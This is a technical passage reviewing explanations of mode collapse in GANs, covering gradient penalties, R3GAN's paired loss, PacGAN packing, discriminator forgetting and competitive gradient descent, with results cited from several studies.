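R₁ = (β/2)·E_data[‖∇ₓf(x)‖²]

R₂ = (β/2)·E_G[‖∇ₓf(x)‖²]

R₁ applies to real images and R₂ to generated ones, and β sets their strength. When the generator already matches the data, any remaining slope in the discriminator would push the generator away from the match. The penalties drive the slope towards zero, which removes that push. The usual penalty for the Wasserstein GAN keeps slopes close to 1 instead, so training can continue to oscillate. Huang and colleagues proved that training with the paired loss and either penalty converges if it starts close enough to the solution.

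In the stacked-digit runs described earlier, which started far from equilibrium, R₁ alone failed under the paired loss too, as the discriminator's gradients on generated images exploded. The table gives the results with both penalties.

| Loss, with both penalties | Modes covered, of 1,000 | KL(p_G‖p_data) |
|---|---|---|
| standard | 693 | 0.927 |
| paired | 1,000 | 0.078 |

If the divergence is in natural logarithms, the standard GAN's output was as varied as an even spread over 396 modes, while the paired GAN's output was as varied as an even spread over 925. Both GANs used the same networks and penalties, so the difference seems to come from the loss.

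This is a problem for Goodfellow's explanation because his best-reply argument also applies to the paired loss. Against a fixed discriminator, the generator still does best by giving each sample the highest possible f(y), whichever real sample it is paired with, so its best reply is still to send every z to a single point where f is highest. If that best reply caused collapse, training with the paired loss should collapse as readily as training with the standard one.

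The learning rates that worked are also hard to reconcile with his account, which implies that a faster generator should bring training closer to the max-min order and make collapse more likely. Sun and colleagues found that the paired loss needed a higher learning rate for the generator than for the discriminator. On photographs of churches and towers, the generator's rate was five times the discriminator's, yet the images looked better than those from the standard loss. However, the researchers judged these images only by eye and did not count modes.

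The full R3GAN network also covered all 1,000 stacked-digit modes, with a divergence of 0.029. Huang and colleagues list StyleGAN2 at 940 modes and a divergence of 0.42. They used recall to measure variety on natural images. R3GAN's recall was 0.49 on FFHQ faces at 256 × 256 pixels, compared with 0.43 for StyleGAN2. Its recall on 64 × 64 ImageNet photographs was 0.59, slightly below the roughly 0.63 of many diffusion models.

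Much of R3GAN's image quality comes from its architecture. The new loss lowered a stripped-down StyleGAN2's FID on faces only from 12.46 to 11.65, and modern network blocks then lowered it to 7.05. Huang and colleagues have not tested the method on large text-to-image tasks or on ImageNet at higher resolutions. *Beyond Data Scarcity Optimizing R3GAN for Medical Image Generation from Small Datasets* (2025) uses R3GAN to generate images of embryos from limited data.

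### A discriminator that cannot see what is missing

If the discriminator does not detect that variety is missing, the generator cannot learn to restore it. Arora and colleagues proved that when a generator produces only a fixed set of m samples drawn from the data, and m is large enough, then with high probability no discriminator with p weights can tell the generator from the data by more than ε. The required m is proportional to p·log(p/ε)/ε², as is the number of generators in their approximate mixed equilibrium.

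The bound grows with p because a discriminator with more weights can represent more functions. For any one fixed discriminator, the average score over m random samples is close to the average over all the data, and the chance of an error larger than ε shrinks exponentially with mε². The number of noticeably different discriminators grows only exponentially with p, up to a logarithmic factor. Once mε² is large compared with p, the average score over the m samples is therefore close to the average over the full distribution for all discriminators at once.

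An unlimited discriminator could distinguish smoothly distributed data from any finite set of samples, because the Jensen-Shannon divergence between them has its maximum value, log 2. Real discriminators are limited, so GANs instead minimise what Arora and colleagues call a neural net distance, which can be almost zero even for a generator with very little variety. More training examples do not help, because the limit comes from the discriminator's size.

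This predicts that larger discriminators should produce more varied generators, whatever the order of play. The stacked-digit results of Metz and colleagues fit that prediction, since coverage rose with discriminator size. Those discriminators were extremely small. Even after *PacGAN* enlarged them to accept four images at a time, they had only 747 and 2,213 weights.

The theorem is less relevant to severe collapse, because a generator that draws only one digit is easy to detect, and a discriminator with millions of weights should detect far subtler gaps. The theorem also does not imply that a generator will lose variety, only that the discriminator may be unable to detect the loss if it happens.

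*PacGAN* addresses mode collapse by giving the discriminator more information instead of more capacity. Its method, packing, has the discriminator classify several samples together. This enlarges only the discriminator's input layer and leaves the generator and the loss unchanged.

For example, the data might contain ten equally common digits. Generator 1 leaves out two and draws the other eight 12.5% of the time each. Generator 2 draws all ten, five of them 14% of the time each and the other five 6% of the time each. The table gives the total variation distance between real and generated groups of digits, which measures how well an ideal discriminator could tell them apart.

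| Digits shown together | Generator 1, two digits missing | Generator 2, no digits missing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 0.59 | 0.34 |

The two generators are equally far from the data when compared on single digits, but the one that lost modes becomes much easier to detect with larger groups. *PacGAN* proves a general version of this result, so packing makes the min-max objective itself penalise missing modes more heavily.

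Packing produced large gains on several benchmarks. In the stacked-digit test described earlier, where packing restored all 1,000 modes, packing samples in pairs also lowered the divergence from 4.50 to 0.06. On a grid of 25 clusters, an ordinary GAN covered 17.3, and packing two, three and four samples raised this to 23.8, 24.6 and 24.8. The small Wasserstein GAN's coverage of stacked-digit modes rose from 314.3 to 927.6 with pairs and to 965.7 with groups of four.

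Extra weights do not seem to explain these gains. On stacked digits, packing four images increased the number of weights in the discriminator by only about 0.3%. On the grid, varying the number of weights by an order of magnitude had little effect on any of the methods, although the results were noisy.

Showing the discriminator several samples at once does not always help, either. Minibatch discrimination, an older technique, adds a layer that compares the samples in a batch. In the same stacked-digit test, it covered only 24.5 modes, fewer than the unmodified GAN. Training was very unstable, possibly because the discriminator had 48 million weights, compared with 4.3 million.

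Nobody can list the modes for faces, so *PacGAN* uses a test that Arora and colleagues had suggested. Three people looked for near-duplicates among the most similar faces in a batch of 1,024. A generator with about 760,000 equally likely faces would produce a duplicate in half of these batches, so the test can detect a loss of variety that a small sample would not reveal.

| Relative size of discriminator | Batches with duplicates, standard GAN | Batches with duplicates, pairs |
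|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 33% |
| 4 | 42% | 0% |
| 16 | 86% | 0% |
| 25 | 65% | 17% |

Packing reduced duplicates at every discriminator size. Under the capacity account, the standard GAN should have improved steadily as its discriminator grew, but it did not. Each figure comes from only 20 batches, and a larger discriminator may have been harder to train.

Packing is weaker evidence against Goodfellow's account than the paired loss, because packing changes the generator's best reply. Suppose a fixed discriminator gives high scores to pairs that contain both A and B and low scores to AA and BB. A generator that produces A with probability p and B otherwise makes a mixed pair with probability 2p(1 − p). This is highest at p = 1/2, so the generator's best reply is to produce both equally often instead of a single point. Packing could therefore restore modes even if training followed the max-min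 order.

### Forgetting earlier samples

A discriminator trains on the generator's current samples, not its earlier ones. Thanh-Tung and Tran (2018), in *Catastrophic forgetting and mode collapse in GANs*, argue that each new generator is therefore a new task for the discriminator. Neural networks tend to lose what they learned before when they learn a new task, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. The discriminator could forget how to reject earlier samples, and the generator could then return to them. Liang, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Generative Adversarial Network Training is a Continual Learning Problem*, independently proposed the same explanation for generators that return to modes they had left.

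Thanh-Tung and Tran trained a GAN on a ring of eight clusters and plotted the direction in which the discriminator's score rose at each point. While the generated samples were all in one place, the score increased with distance from them, whether or not there were real data in that direction. The directions at neighbouring samples were almost parallel, so the samples moved as a group instead of spreading out. By iteration 3,500, the discriminator classified as real the points where the generator's samples had been at iteration 3,000. The samples went round the ring indefinitely.

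They also studied discriminators trained on images. For each real image, they moved along a random direction in pixel space and recorded the score. A good discriminator should score the real image higher than the noisy versions on either side. On MNIST, the score instead fell steadily along the direction at iteration 100,000 and rose steadily at iteration 200,000. This pattern appeared in all ten runs. Many of the noisy versions were much further from the image than any other digit would be, so the plots are better evidence of the discriminator's broad slope than of how it judges digits.

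The problem varied with the network and the data. In a convolutional GAN trained on CelebA, the discriminator's score had local peaks at many real faces, and the generator produced recognisable faces. In a GAN of the same type trained on CIFAR-10, the discriminator did not separate real images from noisy ones, and the generator's output kept changing.

However, forgetting alone does not explain the cycle. In the earlier example with two outcomes, A and B, the generator cycles even against a discriminator that always replies perfectly, if the generator moves too far each time. Once the generator has moved entirely to B, a discriminator that still rejected A because of old samples would be wrong.

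Forgetting matters more at points that were never close to the data, or when the discriminator no longer recognises distant real examples. A perfect discriminator would give every neglected mode a high score, but the discriminators on the ring had no peaks there. Without those peaks, the generator gets poor directions even if it moves slowly.

The forgetting account predicts that a discriminator with a better memory should reduce cycling, without any change in the order or speed of the players. Liang and colleagues tested this by adding a penalty to the discriminator's training:

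(λ/2) Σ Sᵢ(φᵢ − φ̄ᵢ)²

Here φᵢ is one of the discriminator's weights, φ̄ᵢ is an average of its past values, and Sᵢ measures how important the weight was for recognising earlier samples. Older samples gradually lose influence, so the discriminator is not tied to its poor early versions. The generator trains as before. They reported better images on CelebA and CIFAR-10 and better generated captions. These improvements support the account, but a penalty on changes in the weights also slows and steadies the discriminator, which could itself improve the results.

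Memory does not always help. In the ring experiment by Metz and colleagues, the saved discriminators retained information about old samples but made training less stable, probably because their scores away from those samples were misleading.

Gradient penalties may also counter forgetting. On MNIST, Thanh-Tung and Tran compared the non-saturating GAN with three GANs with gradient penalties, all trained with Adam. Without a penalty, the image for a given z kept changing from one digit to another. With any of the three penalties, many images kept the same digit throughout training, the samples were more varied, and every real image they examined remained a local peak in the discriminator's score. On the ring, a penalty on real examples made the arrows around each real point lead towards it.

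This success does not show that forgetting was the cause, since a gradient penalty also damps rotation and limits the discriminator's slopes. In the stacked-digit experiments of Huang and colleagues, the standard GAN with two penalties was stable but still missed 307 modes, which limits how much a penalty can explain.

### Fitting the generator to moving targets

In *GANs as Gradient Flows that Converge* (2022), Yu-Jui Huang and Yuchong Zhang look for the cause of GAN failures in the generator's update. In their idealized model, the discriminator gives each generated sample a direction, every sample moves freely, and the distribution of samples converges to the data distribution. A real generator cannot move its samples freely. They show that a GAN update is equivalent to choosing a nearby target for each sample and taking a gradient step that reduces the mean squared error between the samples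 and their targets. The step may fit the targets badly, and they argue that this alone can make a GAN diverge. A poor fit could also make the generator lose a mode, as in the earlier example where shared weights moved one sample away from its mode although the discriminator had given it the correct direction.

If this account is right, taking several generator steps towards the same targets before the discriminator changes should reduce mode collapse. On Goodfellow's account, extra generator steps against a fixed discriminator should make collapse worse, because they bring the generator closer to its best reply. Fixed targets limit how far each sample can move, whereas a fixed discriminator lets the generator keep moving towards the point the discriminator scores highest. An experiment that compared the two kinds of extra step, with the same networks and number of updates, could show whether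 collapse comes from the generator fitting its targets poorly or from its moving after the discriminator.

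## The case that simultaneous training helps GANs

Schäfer and colleagues argue that GANs produce good images because both networks train at once and the discriminator never reaches its best reply. In their view, the min-max problem has no useful solution for images, so they reject the assumption behind most of the explanations so far, that a GAN would do better if its training came closer to solving that problem. If they are right, pushing the discriminator all the way to its best reply is the wrong way to fix collapse.

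### The GAN dilemma

Schäfer (2020), in the blog post *How do GANs generate?*, presents the argument as a dilemma. A discriminator causes trouble both when it can give any score to any image and when there is a limit on how steeply its scores can change between similar images.

An unrestricted discriminator can nearly always win. A training set is finite, and a generator with smoothly spread output almost never reproduces a training image exactly, so the discriminator can output 0.999 within a tiny distance of each training image and 0.001 everywhere else. As that distance shrinks, V approaches 2·log 0.999, or about −0.002, for any such generator. In the earlier example, which treated each of ten equally common digits as a single outcome, a generator that produced every digit got −1.386 and one that produced only 1s got −0.335. If the discriminator can distinguish individual images, both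 generators get almost zero, and the min-max objective no longer penalises collapse.

More data may not help, because a powerful discriminator can single out the thin part of pixel space that real images occupy, much as it singles out individual points.

The Wasserstein GAN takes the second option and limits how much the discriminator's score can change per unit of distance between images. Most versions use the Euclidean distance between pixel values, which matches human judgement badly. In a 32 × 32 image of black and white stripes, each one pixel wide, with pixel values 0 and 1, shifting the stripes sideways by one pixel changes every pixel. The distance is √1024 = 32, although the two images look the same. Blacking out a 10 × 10 square changes only 50 pixels, for a distance of about 7. Schäfer and colleagues found the same problem in photographs with rough textures, where slight warping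 puts dark pixels in place of bright ones.

Real discriminators don't quite fit either option, because the size and design of the network limit the scores it can learn. Schäfer and colleagues accept this, and even think that a GAN's measure of visual similarity comes from the network's built-in tendencies. But they argue that a fully trained discriminator's scores no longer reflect that similarity, because it confidently rejects every generated image, even those that are nearly right.

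### Points that only joint training keeps stable

Their alternative is implicit competitive regularisation, in which some points are stable when both players take gradient steps but unstable when one player trains alone. The origin of x² + 10xy + y² is such a point if x, the minimiser, learns faster than y, the maximiser.

In this example, the players restrain each other. They start at x = 0 and y = 1, with step sizes of 0.09 for x and 0.01 for y. The slope in y is 2, so y rises to 1.02, and if x stayed fixed, y would keep rising forever. But in the same step x moves to −0.9, which changes the slope in y to −6.96, so y falls on the next step. Schäfer's post describes this as exposure to a counterattack.

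The effect is stronger when the player that would otherwise diverge learns slowly. Schäfer and colleagues infer that joint training of a GAN tends to stay near points where the discriminator is slow to improve. To connect such points with good images, they hypothesize that the discriminator learns to detect a flaw faster when the flaw is more obvious to the human eye. If the discriminator is slow to learn a generator's flaws, people would then barely notice them. The post acknowledges that this hypothesis has not been rigorously verified.

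The hypothesis also has a gap where mode collapse is concerned, because a generator could make images without visible flaws and still lack modes.

Schäfer and colleagues tested the idea on a toy problem in which a pair of numbers represents a distribution. The target is (2, 2), but the generator can produce only pairs whose product is at most e, about 2.72. If it gets the first number right, the second can be at most 1.36. The discriminator receives the first number multiplied by 100, so it learns to detect errors in that number much faster than in the second. Both networks have 28 weights.

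In 13 of 20 runs with simultaneous gradient steps, the generator spent long periods with the first number right and the second wrong. This compromise suited the discriminator's sensitivity, although no term in the objective specified that sensitivity. Training eventually left this state and diverged.

### The checkpoint experiment

To look for the same effect in a real GAN, Schäfer and colleagues trained one on MNIST with simultaneous gradient steps. After 9,000 iterations, progress had stalled and the digits looked good. From this checkpoint, they kept training both networks in one run, and in another they froze the generator and trained only the discriminator. The discriminator's scores on 500 real and 500 generated digits changed much faster when it trained alone.

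An earlier version of the experiment used Adam and tracked the loss. With the generator frozen, the discriminator continued training from the checkpoint and reduced its loss by orders of magnitude. A new discriminator trained from scratch did about as well. The checkpoint discriminator was therefore not even locally optimal against that generator, so the GAN had not found even a local solution to the min-max problem. Berard and colleagues had already ruled out a Nash equilibrium for many GANs by finding that good generators sit at saddle points.

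Schäfer and colleagues then froze the overtrained discriminator and trained only the generator. Within 40 iterations, the discriminator's loss rose by two orders of magnitude, well above its value at the checkpoint. When they froze the checkpoint discriminator instead, training the generator for 100 iterations did not significantly raise the loss. The overtrained discriminator was better against one particular generator but far easier to exploit. Farnia and Ozdaglar's generators did exploit ordinary discriminators, but they trained for 10,000 steps.

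This is good evidence that successful GANs can stay well short of the discriminator's best reply, but weaker evidence for the dilemma. The discriminator in the 9,000-iteration experiment had about 1.1 million weights, while MNIST has 60,000 training digits, so it may have improved by memorising them. It may also have learned to detect real flaws in the generated digits, in which case a stronger discriminator would still have given the generator useful feedback. Scores on real digits that the discriminator had never seen could distinguish these explanations, but the 500 real test digits came from the training set.

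Joint training had not fully converged either. Schäfer writes in a post that the networks kept changing, and suggests that implicit competitive regularisation only slows divergence by making the networks spiral outward instead of moving straight out.

### Competitive gradient descent

If mutual restraint keeps a GAN stable, players that anticipate each other should be more stable still. Schäfer and colleagues illustrated this in a 2019 workshop paper with the game

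V = −exp(x²) − αxy + exp(y²)

where α is large. Each player gains without limit by moving away from zero while the other stays still, so the game has no Nash equilibrium. Suppose that x = 0, y = 2 and nobody may move further than 1 per round. If y assumes that x will stay put, it moves to 3. If y takes account of x's aim, it expects x to move to 1, where the term −αxy punishes a large y, and so it moves to 1 instead. Players that don't anticipate each other circle for a while and then run off to infinity. Players that do anticipate each other settle into a repeating loop.

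Schäfer and Anandkumar (2019), in *Competitive Gradient Descent*, turned anticipation into a practical training method. An ordinary gradient step minimises a straight-line approximation of the loss plus a penalty for moving far. A straight-line approximation has no term that depends on both players' moves, so each player in effect treats the other as fixed. Competitive gradient descent adds the simplest such term. Let Δθ and Δφ be the generator's and discriminator's next moves. In each round, the two networks play a small local game:

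the generator minimises Δθ·∇θV + Δθ·V_θφΔφ + ‖Δθ‖²/(2η)

the discriminator maximises Δφ·∇φV + Δθ·V_θφΔφ − ‖Δφ‖²/(2η)

Here V_θφ contains the mixed second derivatives, which measure how one network's move changes the other's slope. Setting each player's derivative to zero gives its best reply to the other's move:

Δθ = −η(∇θV + V_θφΔφ)

Δφ = η(∇φV + V_φθΔθ)

At the local game's only Nash equilibrium, both equations hold. Substituting each into the other gives the update:

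Δθ = −η(I + η²V_θφV_φθ)⁻¹(∇θV + ηV_θφ∇φV)

Δφ = η(I + η²V_φθV_θφ)⁻¹(∇φV − ηV_φθ∇θV)

Without the inverse, each player assumes that the other will take an ordinary gradient step. Expanding the inverse as a series adds further levels, in which each player anticipates that the other is anticipating it, and so on. The inverse also shortens moves in directions where the players affect each other strongly.

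In the game V = xy, a simultaneous gradient step with step size η multiplies x² + y² by 1 + η², while a step of competitive gradient descent divides it by the same factor. For V = αxy, the divisor is 1 + α²η², so stronger interaction speeds up convergence. Schäfer and Anandkumar tested this game with η = 0.2 and found that competitive gradient descent converged at α = 6, while consensus optimisation and optimistic gradient descent diverged. Consensus optimisation penalises large gradients, and optimistic gradient descent extrapolates from the last change in the gradient.

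Kishan (2020), in *Reproducibility Challenge NeurIPS 2019 Report on "Competitive Gradient Descent"*, replicated these results but reported that the method failed at α = 3 from starting points on the line y = 5x/3. But the formula converges from every starting point. The first step from that line makes x exactly zero, so the failure probably comes from the software that solves for the update.

The method treats both players alike and favours neither order of play, whereas unrolling simulates only the discriminator's reply. In the two quadratic games from earlier, with steps of 0.03, this method multiplies the distance from the origin by 0.987 per step at the local minimax point and by 0.956 at the local maximin point. It therefore converges to both, so, as with unrolling, we can't tell from an improvement in a GAN which order ordinary training had been following.

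### Results on clusters and photographs

The clearest test of mode coverage used two-dimensional data in two clusters about 0.77 apart, each with standard deviation 0.1. Under every method tested, the generator first moved back and forth between the clusters. With competitive gradient descent, it then divided its output evenly between them at all four step sizes, from 0.005 to 0.4. Consensus optimisation, optimistic gradient descent and a third correction method became unstable. Kishan also replicated this result, and found that the failed generators sent their output far from the data or collapsed to zero. Schäfer and Anandkumar did not claim that the other methods would fail with careful tuning, and the comparison did not include ordinary gradient descent-ascent.

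Schäfer and colleagues combined the method with adaptive step sizes, called the result ACGD, and compared it with Adam on CIFAR-10 photographs. They tried the original and Wasserstein losses with weight penalties, spectral normalisation, a gradient penalty or no regularisation. ACGD achieved the highest inception score using the Wasserstein loss with no regularisation, about 10% higher than Adam with the same loss and a gradient penalty. Adding the gradient penalty to ACGD lowered its score.

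The success without regularisation is hard to explain on the min-max view. With no limit on the discriminator's slope, doubling all its scores doubles the Wasserstein objective, so the maximum is infinite whenever the discriminator can tell the two distributions apart at all. The generator could not have been minimising that maximum. Something in the joint training must have limited the discriminator, though the networks' design and the small steps may also have contributed.

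ACGD behaved erratically on the original loss with little or no regularisation, though it still scored higher than Adam. It also needed considerably more computation than the best Adam runs, because each update requires solving a linear system.

Mishra, Mishra and colleagues (2024) found almost no advantage in an independent comparison, reported in *A Gauss-Newton Approach for Min-Max Optimization in Generative Adversarial Networks*. They trained a larger network on CIFAR-10 with the Wasserstein loss and tuned each method separately. The table gives the highest inception score in each of three runs.

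| Method | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACGD | 5.55 | 5.52 | 5.60 | 35.34 |
| Adam | 5.38 | 5.65 | 5.58 | 0.186 |
| consensus optimisation | 5.73 | 5.72 | 5.76 | 0.25 |
| their Gauss-Newton method | 5.82 | 5.77 | 5.79 | 0.184 |

ACGD averaged 5.56 and Adam 5.54, but ACGD took about 190 times as long per epoch. In a run of about eight days, Adam did better. Mishra and colleagues also tried ACGD without a gradient penalty, but it performed best with one. This contradicts the result that matters most to Schäfer and colleagues, that joint training with anticipation makes explicit regularisation unnecessary. The workshop paper had acknowledged that a GAN might still need some regularisation against overfitting, as ordinary networks do.

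Neither group measured diversity separately from quality on CIFAR-10. Schäfer and colleagues reported inception scores and FID, both of which combine the two. A generator that made one perfect image of each class could still get a high inception score. On MNIST, Mishra and colleagues judged by eye that the generator trained with Adam repeated digits such as 0 and 2 in a uniform style, while the one trained with ACGD made more varied digits. That is the only sign in these image experiments that anticipation reduces mode collapse, and it is based on small sets of pictures.

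### Why an optimal discriminator helped with two bell curves

The two-Gaussian theorem of Li and colleagues seems to be evidence against simultaneous training, since an optimal discriminator led the generator to the data and gradient-trained discriminators often did not. But Li and colleagues noted that their setting was very different from those in which Arjovsky and Bottou found an optimal discriminator harmful, and these differences could reconcile the results.

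Overlap between the real and generated distributions gives the generator a useful slope in this model. For two bell curves with standard deviation 1, the total variation distance is 0.38 when their means are 1 apart and 0.68 when they are 2 apart. If the standard deviation is 0.1, both distances are within a millionth of 1. An optimal discriminator would then hardly distinguish a generator close to the data from one twice as far away, which is the situation the dilemma describes.

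Whether training the discriminator to its optimum helps the generator depends on the discriminator's capacity relative to the amount of data. The discriminator in the model has only four adjustable numbers, the ends of its two intervals, and it learns from exact averages over the whole distribution, so it has no individual samples to memorise. It would behave almost the same way with a large finite sample. If it had one interval for every training point, however, it could enclose each point in an interval of negligible width, and the objective would approach its maximum of 2 against any generator with smoothly spread output. Optimal-discriminator training, which provably works with two intervals, would then give the generator no guidance. The MNIST discriminator, with about 18 weights per training digit, is much closer to this second case.

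The experiments also have different starting points. Li and colleagues started from random discriminators and mostly wrong generators and tested whether training reaches the data, while the checkpoint experiment started from a good generator and tested what keeps it good. Joint training could be poor at finding the data and still help a generator stay close to it.

Overlap and relative capacity probably explain most of the disagreement, because changing either one in the two-Gaussian model is enough to make an optimal discriminator useless. The brittleness of optimal discriminators explains less of it. In the simulations by Li and colleagues, the optimal discriminator's intervals jumped around wildly once the generator reached the data, because the objective has a kink there, but the generator stayed close to its target.

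This leaves room for a discriminator between the two extremes, which responds well enough to detect missing modes but not so fully that it memorises the data. Farnia and Ozdaglar's trained GANs were stable when the discriminator could make a limited response to the generator, and Schäfer and colleagues suggested that the effect they studied may be related. Zhao describes a similar trade-off, in which a weak discriminator may miss mode collapse, while a stronger one is harder to optimise and needs more samples.

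Recent theory has mostly studied one extreme or the other. Guo and colleagues assume an optimal discriminator at every step, but note that lack of overlap and discriminator overfitting could distort the generator's gradient in practice. Bond and Doğan analyse joint training exactly in their linear model, where both networks see new samples at every step, so memorisation plays no part. Even then, if the generator's built-in feature strengths are lower than those in the data, full recovery can become unstable, and training can settle at a generator that captures the true features only partially.
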